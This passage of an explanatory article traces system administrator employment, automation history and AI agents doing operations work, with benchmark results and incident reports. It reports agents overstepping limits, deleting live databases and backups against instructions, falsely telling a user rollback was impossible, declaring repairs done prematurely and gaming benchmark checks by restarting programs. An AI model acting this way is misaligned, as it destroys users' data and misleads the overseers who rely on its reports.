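| 2024 | 163,000 | – | 331,500 |
| 2025 | – | 314,340 | 323,600 |

The outlook's figure for 2000 can be calculated from the projection of 187,000 extra jobs, an increase of 82%. Its figure for 2016 is still available in a copy on the careers site CareerPlanner, titled *Job Outlook for: Network and Computer Systems Administrators*.

The household figures are the lowest, partly because they cover only full-time employees and partly because people may describe their jobs differently from their employers. The count also jumped by 21% between 2019 and 2020, when the survey adopted new occupational codes, and dropped by 19% between 2023 and 2024. Few administrators fall into the sample, so a change between consecutive years means little. In 2006, when the million posts were forecast to be vacant, the survey estimate was 172,000 administrators, the same as in 2001.

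The counts from the employer survey and the outlook agree much better. Both rose by about half between 2000 and the start of the next decade, and both have fallen since. The outlook's count for 2025 is about 17% below its 2016 count but about 40% above its 2000 count. The occupation therefore grew for at least half of the period covered by IBM's programme and the very different automation that succeeded it.

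The Bureau now expects the number of administrators to decline slowly. Its *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* of August 2025 projected a fall of 4% between 2024 and 2034. A newer projection, quoted in Assessment.com's careers guide of the same title, puts the fall at 4.1%, from 323,600 in 2025 to 310,400 in 2035, or about 1,300 jobs a year. Employers would still fill about 13,400 posts a year as people retired or changed occupation.

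These projections deserve some caution. Early in the 2010s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 28% growth by 2020, which would have brought the total to nearly 444,000. The Stack reported that the Bureau still expected slight growth in 2023 and began predicting a decline in 2024. The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau warns that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster, which is a serious limitation now that AI agents can do some of an administrator's work.

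### Work that moved to other job titles

The number of system administrators can fall without a matching drop in the work they used to do. In explaining its projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote that software was automating a growing share of the tasks and that "DevOps engineers and similar roles, including software developers" were taking over the duties. In *DevOps*, the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for both. Companies have also moved work to outside providers that run their networks.

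The trend in database jobs depends on which titles are counted. The number of database administrators fell 35%, from 108,000 in 2000 to 69,990 in May 2025. But the Bureau now counts *database architects*, who design databases, as a separate occupation with 67,140 people. Including them turns the fall into a rise of 27%, though this probably exaggerates the growth, since the survey in 2000 would have put some of today's architects in other categories. Still, fewer people now look after databases day to day, as IBM and Oracle intended, while more people plan them.

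Security work also got its own job title. Nearly half of the administrators in the 2001 SAGE survey said security was one of their duties, and the employer survey of 2000 had no separate category for security work. By May 2025 there were 190,650 information security analysts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* excludes them from the count of system administrators, as did the May 2011 edition.

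The number of operators under the two old titles rose by 12% between 2000 and 2025, from 342,000 to 384,000. If database architects and security analysts also count as operators, the number rose by 88%, to 642,000. The Bureau has no category for site reliability engineers or DevOps engineers, so neither total includes them. Many are presumably among the 1.69 million software developers, a group that has more than doubled since 2000.

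Some of this change is only a change of job title. John Rofrano, an IBM engineer quoted by The Stack, complained that many advertisements for DevOps engineers described a system administrator's job with some extra automation. DevOps engineers were paid more, however, earning an average of about $119,000 in 2024 compared with about $74,000 for system administrators, according to the jobs site Indeed.

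The old title has also become less common in the places with the most automation. In May 2023, elementary and secondary schools employed 12,920 system administrators and local governments employed 16,330. The industry that includes cloud computing and web hosting employed only 7,500, and the one that includes web search companies employed 630. Large technology companies have offices in several of these categories, so the last two figures are incomplete. But the typical American system administrator clearly doesn't work for a company like Google. A school district with a few dozen mismatched servers benefits much less from cluster management than Google does, although it can rent email from a company that uses it.

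In 2000, the average system administrator earned 92% of the average for computer and mathematical occupations. By May 2025, the figure was 86% ($103,680 compared with $120,080). Database administrators' pay fell from 96% to 92% of the same average over the same period. These declines suggest that much of the harder and better-paid work went to people with other titles. If automation had left system and database administrators only the hardest problems, their relative pay would probably have risen.

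### Why automating 95% of the work need not remove any jobs

IBM's manifesto imagined software doing more than 95% of system administration. The effect on employment depends on how many systems there are:

human work = number of systems × work per system × (1 − automated share)

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, and each needs 20 hours of attention a year. That comes to 20,000 hours, or the work of about 11 full-time administrators. If software takes over 95% of the work, each server needs one hour and the company needs about half an administrator. If the company then grows to 20,000 servers, it again needs 20,000 hours of work and about 11 administrators.

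The number of systems has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − automated share) to keep employment the same. Automating 90% of the work requires tenfold growth, 95% requires twentyfold and 99% a hundredfold. The last few percentage points matter most, because going from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the work that people still do.

Automation can also cause some of the growth, because companies buy more of something when it gets cheaper to run. The size of this effect varies. A search company might find uses for a hundred times as many servers, but a hospital with a working payroll system has no reason to run a second one.

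The number of servers per full-time administrator in the United States rose by roughly a third between 2000 and 2005, from about 39 to 51. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey estimated in 2007 that installed servers increased from 5.6 million to 10.3 million over that period, while full-time administrators in the household survey increased from 144,000 to 201,000. The survey is erratic, so the ratio is imprecise. META Group had forecast that staffing ratios would double by 2008, which would have required faster growth.

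The largest companies later far exceeded the forecasts. In 2013 Delfina Eberly, who ran Facebook's data centre operations, said that each technician looked after at least 20,000 servers. Jonathan Eunice had thought it incredibly difficult to manage 4,000 by hand, and Facebook used software instead. But the ratio counts only the technicians who repair hardware, not the engineers who wrote the repair software or kept Facebook's programs running, so it is a poor measure of the labour needed for the whole system.

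Google came closest to a direct test of the 95% figure. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016), the company's book about its methods, describes the team that ran its advertising database. The team moved the database onto Borg, which relocated programs too often for people to switch to a backup copy by hand each time. Engineers automated the switch and then other routine chores, and the cost of operating the database fell by nearly 95%. The team joked that it had automated itself out of a job, but its members used the time to automate other things. This is one well-staffed team's account of its own success, but it does show that IBM's figure was achievable for a single system and that in a growing company the people can move on to the next system.

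### What happened to telephone operators

IBM's manifesto used telephone switching as a precedent. Calls had multiplied so quickly that telephone companies would have struggled to hire enough operators to connect them by hand, and automatic exchanges solved the problem. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, examines how automatic exchanges affected the operators.

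In a manual exchange, a caller told an operator, usually a young woman, whom they wanted to speak to, and she connected the two lines with a cable. With a dial telephone, the caller entered the number and machinery made the connection. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, introduced the machinery one city at a time, and by 1940 it served more than half of the network. Because cities switched in different years, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare employment in cities that had switched and cities that had not.

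After a city switched to automatic exchanges, the number of young women working there as operators fell by between 50% and 80%. Later groups of young women were about as likely to have a job as before, because employment grew in offices and restaurants. But ten years after the switch, women who had already been operators were less likely to be working than operators in cities that had kept their manual exchanges, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

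Nationally, however, there were more telephone operators in 1950 than in 1920, because Americans were making many more calls and operators still had to connect the long-distance ones. Machines later took over that work too, and AT&T replaced its last manual exchange in 1978, almost sixty years after installing its first automatic one. Only a few thousand telephone operators remain. According to TechInformed, the Bureau expects their number to fall by nearly 28% more by 2035, mainly because companies are adopting automated phone systems.

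The precedent therefore supports Horn's belief that automation could prevent a shortage, but it also shows that an occupation can grow for decades while machines take over its main task, and then almost disappear. The growth in system administrators up to 2016 is equally consistent with the work being hard to automate and with demand temporarily growing faster than automation could meet it.

Most operators in a local telephone exchange spent the day on one task, which a machine could do from start to finish. An administrator, by contrast, installs software, plans upgrades, investigates failures, controls access and answers colleagues' questions. No single machine has taken over all of that work, which may be why the number of administrators has fallen gradually rather than by half in the year a new tool arrived.

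The Bureau's counts also don't follow individuals. The number of system administrators in its outlook fell by nearly 70,000 between 2016 and 2025. Some of them surely became DevOps engineers on higher pay, and others may have ended up like the telephone operators who lost their jobs, but the totals don't distinguish between these outcomes.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the best-known argument about how automation changes the work left to people. Bainbridge was a psychologist who studied people running industrial plants. Her paper is about process control in places such as chemical works and steel mills, where computers were taking over from people who had adjusted valves and temperatures by hand.

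Bainbridge described designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify, which leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody designed as a job. The remaining tasks usually include two particularly difficult ones, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring automatic systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. A more basic problem is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

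Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice and because an operator needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. In manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called to an automated plant in an emergency has to act before having time to do this. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still had skills from running it manually, but that later generations would not.

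Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. In IBM's test, for example, DB2's memory tuning masked much of the slowdown from the deleted indexes.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She recommended regular practice as one of the remedies, either on the real plant or a simulator. Google adopted the same remedy after its London power failure.

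The argument needs some adjustment for computing. Monitoring software pages administrators when something looks wrong, so few of them have to watch a screen. Many also write the automation themselves, so they understand it better than a plant operator would understand a controller bought from a supplier. They can rehearse on test systems and study detailed logs, but none of this fully solves the problem of taking over from the automation. *Site Reliability Engineering* acknowledges that people who lose regular contact with a system also lose practice, and that their understanding of it goes out of date. Engineers also leave, and their successors inherit software that has run by itself for years.

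### What IBM's field studies found

IBM's researchers conducted field studies of administrators before most of this automation existed. In *Field Studies of Computer System Administrators* (2004), Barrett, Kandogan and colleagues found that administrators badly needed better support for planning and rehearsing changes, keeping track of the state of a complex system, and coping with interruptions.

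One web administrator they observed, whom they called George, was trying to connect a new web server to a server that checked users' passwords. The connection kept failing. George spent hours on the problem and consulted one colleague after another by telephone, email and instant message. He had misunderstood how the two servers contacted each other through the firewall between them. His colleagues knew the system mostly from his descriptions, so they had started from the same mistake.

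Software could have made George's change without error if somebody had described it correctly. Modern configuration tools would also have helped by letting his colleagues read the same settings he was reading. But most of the effort went into working out what was true and persuading several people of it, and a tool that makes changes faster does little to help with that. The outages at Amazon and Cloudflare required similar effort, and engineers at Cloudflare searched for an attack that did not exist.

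This is also a reason to doubt that administrators had an easy job before automation removed the routine parts. Very little of George's afternoon was routine. Christine, the database administrator who lost a semicolon, dealt with dull repetition and a confusing failure within the same hour.

### Google's limit on toil

Google tried to keep the routine work from growing. Ben Treynor Sloss, who started its first site reliability team in 2003, described the approach as what happens when a software engineer designs an operations team. The engineers run a service and also have to write software that reduces the work of running it.

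The company calls that work *toil*. In *Site Reliability Engineering*, Vivek Rau defined it as work that tends to be manual, repetitive, automatable and reactive, that leaves the service no better, and that grows in proportion to the service. Restarting a stuck program every morning is toil, but investigating why it gets stuck isn't, even if that is tedious.

Google's rule is that a team should spend no more than half its time on operational work. The last part of Rau's definition explains why a limit is necessary. Suppose ten engineers spend half their time on toil and the service doubles in size. If they have automated nothing, toil now takes up all their time, and when the service doubles again the company has to hire ten more people. If they have used the other half to cut the toil per user by 50%, they still have half their time free after the first doubling. When a team goes over the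 limit, Google can send some of the work back to the developers who wrote the service, which gives those developers a reason to make it easier to run.

Time on call counts toward the same limit. Google's book recommends that an engineer spend at most a quarter of their time on call and handle no more than two incidents in a 12-hour shift. Finding the cause of an incident, fixing it and writing a report takes about six hours on average, so two incidents fill the shift.

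In Google's own surveys, engineers spent an average of about a third of their time on toil, comfortably within the limit, but some reported none and others as much as 80%. The limit also depends on managers being willing to enforce it and on having software engineers to take the work back, which a school with one administrator does not have.

Surveys outside Google give a similar figure and no sign that toil is about to disappear. Catchpoint's *SRE Report 2025* found that the median share of time people spent on toil had risen from 25% to 30%, the first increase in five years. In a Grafana Labs survey of more than 1,200 people that year, respondents named alert fatigue from too many warnings as the biggest obstacle to a faster response. Both companies sell monitoring software meant to help with these problems, and their respondents are not a random sample of operators. Respondents also decide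 for themselves what counts as toil, and their definition may broaden as the worst chores go away.

### When people have to step in

Most evidence on how people deal with failed automation comes from reports that companies write after an outage. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects thousands of these reports. For its 2024 report, Courtney Nash and colleagues studied 189 incidents in which automation played a part and found that people had to help resolve about three-quarters of them.

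That figure is not a failure rate, because companies seldom report faults that software repaired on its own. The database is more useful for showing the roles that automation played. It detected the problem in some incidents, and in others it caused the problem, made the repair harder or gave engineers misleading information. A single system could do several of these in one night.

Amazon's outage of October 2025 had most of these features. The repairs engineers made by hand were little like an administrator's routine work in 2001. The engineers had to understand how several automatic systems were affecting one another in a combination nobody had seen before.

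VOID's earlier reports also cast doubt on mean time to repair, the usual measure of this work. Most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so one bad outage can change a company's mean more than a year of steady improvement. If nine incidents take ten minutes each and the tenth takes 15 hours, the mean is 99 minutes, though no incident lasted close to that long. Better automation can also raise the mean. If software starts fixing the nine short incidents without anyone noticing, the mean for the incidents that people handle rises to 15 hours.

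### Less routine work or harder supervision

The optimistic account is that automation took away routine work and left operators with better jobs. Google's advertising team and the engineers behind Facebook's repair software fit this account well. Few people would want to go back to replacing failed web servers by hand. The growth in security and database design also suggests that companies found other work for skilled people, which is roughly what Ganek had promised database administrators.

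In the pessimistic account, which follows Bainbridge, the remaining operators watch over software that usually works, practise less, and face rarer but stranger emergencies that affect many more customers. The large outages support this account, as does the persistence of alerts and on-call duty.

Both accounts describe real changes, and one person can experience both. An engineer who no longer gets paged for each failed disk may sleep better on most nights but have a far worse time when the failover system goes wrong. The field studies and toil surveys count against the strongest version of either account, because operators in 2004 already spent much of their time on confusing problems, and their successors still spend a good part of theirs on chores.

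There is no measurement of the same kind of work before and after automation. The 2001 SAGE survey covered working hours and on-call duty, but not how much of the work was routine or how hard the incidents were. There is good evidence that routine work per server has fallen enormously, but without such a baseline, the claim that an operator's job has become harder overall rests on Bainbridge's argument and a collection of severe incidents.

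## AI agents as system operators

In 2004, system operators spent much of their day working out what had gone wrong, and earlier automation did little to help. Companies have begun to give some of this work to AI agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with software tools.

### How an agent handles an incident

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that connects it to a company's systems. The program sends the model its instructions, the alert and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as one for the last ten minutes of a service's logs. The program fetches the logs, adds them to the earlier text and sends it all back to the model. This continues until the model indicates that the job is finished or time runs out.

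Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, a test of such agents, included a fault in which one service had lost a setting it needed to send requests. An agent might handle a fault like that as follows:

1. It reads an alert that a fifth of a shop's checkouts are failing.
2. It requests error logs, response times and the current settings of the services involved.
3. It forms a hypothesis. The logs show that the payment service is trying to contact an empty address, so a setting is probably missing.
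4. It proposes restoring the setting or, if it has permission, restores it.
5. It checks the failure rate again. If checkouts are still failing, it looks for another explanation.

In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents typically ran 19 to 28 commands that only read information before they changed anything.

AI agents that operate systems follow IBM's control loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, but their analysis is very different from that of earlier tools. A Kubernetes controller compares a system's actual state with its desired state, and a rule covers only the events its author thought of. A language model can combine an unfamiliar error message with source code, a colleague's notes and general knowledge of how such systems fail, so it can try to diagnose faults that nobody wrote a rule for. People can also give it goals in plain language, as Horn had wanted in 2001.

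Agents also avoid some of the obstacles that delayed IBM's design. IBM wanted a common format for events so that software could compare one product's logs with another's, but a language model can read both in their original formats. It can use the same commands as a human operator, so nobody has to build a separate autonomic manager for each component.

This flexibility makes an agent harder to test than a rule, because the same alert can lead to different actions on different days. Plain-language instructions also leave things out, as Kephart's patching rule did. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents with incomplete instructions overstepped the limits of their task in 56% to 68% of runs.

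### The first direct test of IBM's idea

In 2024 Zhiyang Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?* They gave language-model agents control of Sock Shop, a small demonstration website made of separate services. Agents looked after individual services, and a higher-level manager divided up the work. This arrangement was close to IBM's hierarchy of autonomic managers.

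The researchers reported significant progress towards the third level of a five-level scale they devised for the study, separate from IBM's. The agents could detect and resolve some problems in Sock Shop, the test application, but it is tiny compared with a bank's systems. Its design is also public, so the model may have seen it in training.

No model's training data includes a real company's settings and habits. To address this, Yu, Yang and colleagues had agents learn how a service works by exploring it, starting with easier tasks, in *Enabling Autonomic Microservice Management through Self-Learning Agents*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers. Their system needed no prior knowledge of how the service was configured. IBM had expected autonomic managers to learn about their managed elements in a similar way.

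### Early benchmarks and their loopholes

Detecting a fault, finding its cause and repairing it need separate scores, because an agent can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, was an early test of agents on running systems. According to *RIVA* (2026), it deploys an application, injects faults, generates traffic and collects the resulting data. In *AOI* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, detected 25% of faults, found one of 13 root causes and completed one of 13 repairs when it used AIOpsLab's own basic agent. With the more elaborate agent that *AOI* introduced, the same model detected 91% of faults, found five root causes and completed seven repairs. So the program around the model can matter a great deal, although 13 tasks is a very small sample.

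*ITBench* (2025), published by IBM and its academic partners, contains 94 scenarios, 42 of which concern keeping services running. The agents of the time resolved only about one in eight of those 42. They also did badly at detecting unusual cloud spending, with an F1 score of 0.35, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

Both tests could count a failed repair as a success. AIOpsLab checked only that every service was running afterwards, and ITBench only that the alert had cleared. According to Clark and colleagues, a simple loop that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. Restarting is often a good way to restore service, as Microsoft and Facebook had found, but a benchmark that lets an agent pass so many problems by restarting programs doesn't measure whether it can do more.

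### Scores in 2026

Clark and colleagues' SREGym benchmark, released in May 2026, has 90 problems and checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. It also adds brief, unrelated disturbances to distract the agent. Without these disturbances, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model was best at diagnosis, correctly diagnosing 73% of failures. Stratus, an agent built for operations work, had the best repair score, 79%.

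Agents scored higher on repair than on diagnosis, partly because an agent can fix a problem it has misdiagnosed. Depending on the agent and the conditions, 22% to 62% of wrong diagnoses still ended in a successful repair. Some agents tried a familiar remedy for the symptom, and others tried again after detecting that the failure had continued.

Unfamiliar failures were much harder. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems from older benchmarks, but only 28% of those from 13 new kinds. In one new problem, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application in three runs each, and neither suggested checking the disk.

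Other tests cover only diagnosis. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* tested models on saved records of 59 incidents, and every leading model scored below 50%. A model gets credit only if it names every component that contributed to the failure, and it loses marks for naming components that did not. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, took the fewest steps per task but is not in the top three.

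*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) has 754 recorded cases and also checks whether the agent gathered the evidence for its answer. Fu and colleagues report that agents reached 76% accuracy but completed the chain of evidence only 38% of the time. An operator who has to approve a repair needs that evidence to tell a correct guess from a wrong one before anyone acts on it.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents on duty for 90 minutes instead of giving them one incident at a time. About 60 faults arrived during the first hour, with around six active at once. Some came from plausible code changes that had passed the usual tests. Every two minutes, the agent got up to 110 seconds to work. The researchers removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counted only if it took effect before then.

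The best agent linked 78% of faults to the right alerts and identified 49% of the causes, but no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults. A runbook of fixed rules, which used no language model, achieved that highest repair rate. One agent increased disrupted traffic by half compared with doing nothing. These results probably understate what agents can do, since Tian and colleagues used cheaper models and far more faults than would normally occur in an hour. With only five faults per run, one agent handled 17% from start to finish, compared with none in the full test.

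Incident-Arena (Fu et al., October 2026) has the strictest test of repair and used some of the strongest models. Its 20 tasks run on two real business applications and an imitation of the messaging service Slack. An agent has an hour to make the repair. The researchers then keep customer traffic running for three minutes, restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and check that the agent has left protected data and settings alone. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time, but it had only about 60 runs, so its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is uncertain.

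| Test | Detection | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab, GPT-4o mini with basic agent (*AOI*) | 25% | 8% | 8% |
| SREGym, best in each column (Clark and colleagues) | – | 73% | 79% |
| ITBench-AA, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis) | – | 56% | – |
| SRE-Marathon, best in each column (Tian and colleagues) | 78% | 49% | 2% |
| Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra (Fu and colleagues) | – | – | 64% |

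The tests got harder between May and October because the old ones had become too easy for agents. The rows use different faults and standards, so the fall from 79% to 64% doesn't mean that agents got worse.

### Agents that found the fix and still failed

The Incident-Arena agents acted quickly, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. An average attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28. In more than half of all runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed.

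About half of the others failed because the agent declared success too early, while a backlog was still clearing or duplicate records left by the original fault still needed to be removed. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check. In 38 runs, for example, the agent fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

More reasoning effort improved results only slightly. Fu and colleagues tested eight models at five levels of reasoning effort, and the success rate rose from 39% at the lowest level to 44% at the highest, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

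These agents were good at diagnosing faults and planning repairs, the part of the loop that IBM's programme had found hardest. They were weaker at measuring the result and stopping when the target was reached, which a thermostat does reliably. Ordinary software could do some of this checking for them, for example by keeping an incident open until the service has been healthy for ten minutes.

Human operators still do much better than automated methods on at least one test. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, where database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems and the best automated method repaired 17.9%.

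### What Amazon and Microsoft sell

Amazon introduced AWS DevOps Agent in December 2025. When an alert arrives, the agent looks for the cause and writes a repair plan. At launch, it left the repair to the customer's engineers. Amazon estimated that the agent found the root cause in more than 86% of the cases Amazon's own teams gave it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, an early customer, said the agent took under 15 minutes to find a fault that would have taken an experienced engineer hours.

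Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, introduced in May 2025, can also make changes. In review mode, it waits for a person to approve each change. In autonomous mode, it acts alone within the permissions the customer has given it. Microsoft said the agent had saved the company's own teams more than 20,000 hours of engineering work.

| Product | What it may do without approval | Closest of IBM's five levels |
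|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent, at launch | Investigate and recommend | Predictive |
| Azure SRE Agent, review mode | Investigate and recommend; it makes the change once somebody approves | Between predictive and adaptive |
| Azure SRE Agent, autonomous mode | Investigate and make changes within its permissions | Adaptive |

None of these agents reaches IBM's top level, where software would manage everything together under business policies. An autonomous Azure agent can restart a service to meet a response-time target, but a person has to decide whether the target matters and which services the agent may act on.

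The companies' figures are hard to compare with the benchmark results. Amazon's 86% is its own estimate, covers only diagnosis, and comes from systems its engineers know very well. Incidents at one company also tend to repeat, which should make them easier to diagnose than a benchmark's deliberately varied faults. Microsoft's figure for hours saved doesn't show how often the agent was wrong. Tian and colleagues mention both products but did not test them.

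Production evidence from outside these two companies concerns narrower jobs, such as finding faulty machines in the *SIGMA* training cluster. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, also cites production results for agents that choose from a limited set of repairs. Such agents are far from having general control of a company's systems, but most successful automation in this field began with similar limits.

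### How reliable an agent has to be to act alone

Suppose that the right action ends an outage an hour sooner than waiting for a person would, and that a wrong action causes 20 more hours of outage. If the agent is right with probability *p*, the average saving in hours is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 20

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. An agent that is right 90% of the time would save nine hours over ten incidents and lose 20. At the break-even point, the company takes on the risk of long outages without saving any time on average.

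The 20-hour figure is an assumption, and many wrong actions do far less harm. If a wrong action loses two hours, the threshold falls to 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. A benchmark score is not a direct substitute for *p*, because a failed run may have left the system no worse than before. The important figure is how often an agent's mistakes do serious harm, and few benchmarks measure it.

People don't easily reach 95% either. The administrators in DBA-Bench scored 93.4%, which would be slightly too low if each failure meant 20 lost hours. Real operators protect themselves in other ways, such as rehearsing changes and asking colleagues.

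A company could let an agent act without approval only on the kinds of incident it handles reliably enough. For example, the agent could restart web servers on its own, where it might be right 99% of the time, but have to ask before changing a database. This works only if the company can tell in advance which cases are safe. The agent's confidence is not a reliable guide, because language models sometimes give a wrong diagnosis as confidently as a right one.

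### What a 50% time horizon leaves out

The best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long skilled people usually take to do tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time.

The horizon has grown quickly from about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses a figure of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

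Most incidents take people much less than 27 hours, but this doesn't show that agents can already handle them alone. A 50% success rate is far below the 95% in the example. Under the example's assumptions, a model with that rate would lose an average of 9.5 hours per incident.

Models are more reliable on shorter tasks, and METR's early data allow a rough estimate of how much more. In March 2025 the leading model had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its odds of success were 1 to 1 on tasks of about an hour and 4 to 1 on tasks a quarter as long. If the odds double each time the task length halves, they reach 20 to 1, or a success rate of about 95%, on tasks one-twentieth as long as the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then succeed about 95% of the time on tasks of about 80 minutes.

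That would cover many incidents, but the estimate extrapolates a curve well beyond the range where it fits best. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, in which a failed attempt breaks nothing that customers depend on. In Incident-Arena, the correct repair usually took only a few commands, but the best agent failed more than a third of the time. Finding the commands was often easier than making sure they had worked and nothing else had changed.

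METR's trend is better evidence about the future than about whether unattended repair is safe now. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and the tasks that agents complete reliably should get much longer too.

### How rollback lowers the threshold

Reliability matters less if a company can undo mistakes. If software notices a wrong action and reverses it within 15 minutes, the mistake takes up 0.25 hours instead of 20. The threshold then drops to 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%, so even an agent that was usually wrong could be worth using.

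Rollback sometimes fails, however, and even a small failure rate raises the threshold a lot:

| How often rollback works | Average cost of a wrong action | Threshold for acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 hours | 95% |
| 90% of the time | 2.2 hours | 69% |
| 99% of the time | 27 minutes | 31% |
| Always | 15 minutes | 20% |

When a company can reverse 90% of an agent's mistakes, almost all of the remaining cost comes from the other 10%. Making rollback more reliable can therefore help the company more than buying a better model, and it is a more familiar engineering problem.

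Stratus can undo a failed repair and try something else, and Clark and colleagues attributed its repair score, the highest of any agent, to this feature. But an agent has to notice that a repair failed before it can undo it, and many of the Incident-Arena agents stopped before they could have noticed. A company also can't roll back a leaked password or a payment that has left its account, and it can recover deleted data only if the agent couldn't reach every copy.

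### Agents that damaged live systems

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had told it to make no changes. After the deletion, the agent falsely told him that rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

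In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers their cloud costs. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the agent make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than intended. The company said the interruption affected one service in one region of China, and that it had since required a second person to review access to live systems.

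Clark and colleagues also cite a March 2026 report that Amazon had tightened its controls on code after outages, one of which involved AI. Amazon said an engineer in that case had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal page. The tool didn't need permission to change anything, since the engineer made the change. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving has no better information than the tool.

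The fastest of these failures happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running a Claude model, wiped the company's database in nine seconds and then wrote an apology. The backups were also deleted, according to Smith (2026) in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered the data from its own copies. Railway's chief executive said that the agent had used a key with full permissions and an old command that deleted data immediately. Railway changed the command to delay deletions.

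In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an unreleased season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). According to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, months of work were lost and the agent had access to the production server.

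Most of these agents were writing software or doing tasks other than system operation, but they had an operator's permissions. People make the same mistakes, and human operators deleted live databases they mistook for test ones long before language models existed. An agent can do it faster, though, and its user may never have run a production system and may not know which safeguards to set up.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such cases in which no attacker was involved. Without the number of times agents did the same work safely, this count is weak evidence of how often they cause damage. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells products for controlling what agents can reach.

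### Who may stop an agent

Most published positions hold that people should be able to stop an agent, but they differ on which people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct it, whether by Anthropic, which it should normally trust most, or by the businesses and users it is working for. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. That requirement has not yet taken effect. It would cover agents that serve as safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but few that maintain an ordinary company's website.

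An off switch like the one Lightstone and colleagues wanted for DB2 helps only if somebody has time to use it. The agent at PocketOS finished in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone there to stop it.

When agents act that fast, limiting what they can start matters more than deciding who can stop them. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends giving an agent more authority only after tests at the new level show that it restores service without unacceptable side effects. An agent that has proved good at recommending repairs would have to pass a separate test before making them. IBM's five levels had no such test. Ganek and Corbi expected companies to move up the levels as people grew comfortable with the software's advice, but people can grow comfortable with an agent just because it hasn't made an expensive mistake yet.

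The company that owns the system can also limit an agent without the agent's cooperation. Railway's delay on deletions gives somebody time to notice a bad command, whether it comes from a malfunctioning agent, an attacker or a tired administrator.

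## Why the outcome differed, and what forecasters can infer

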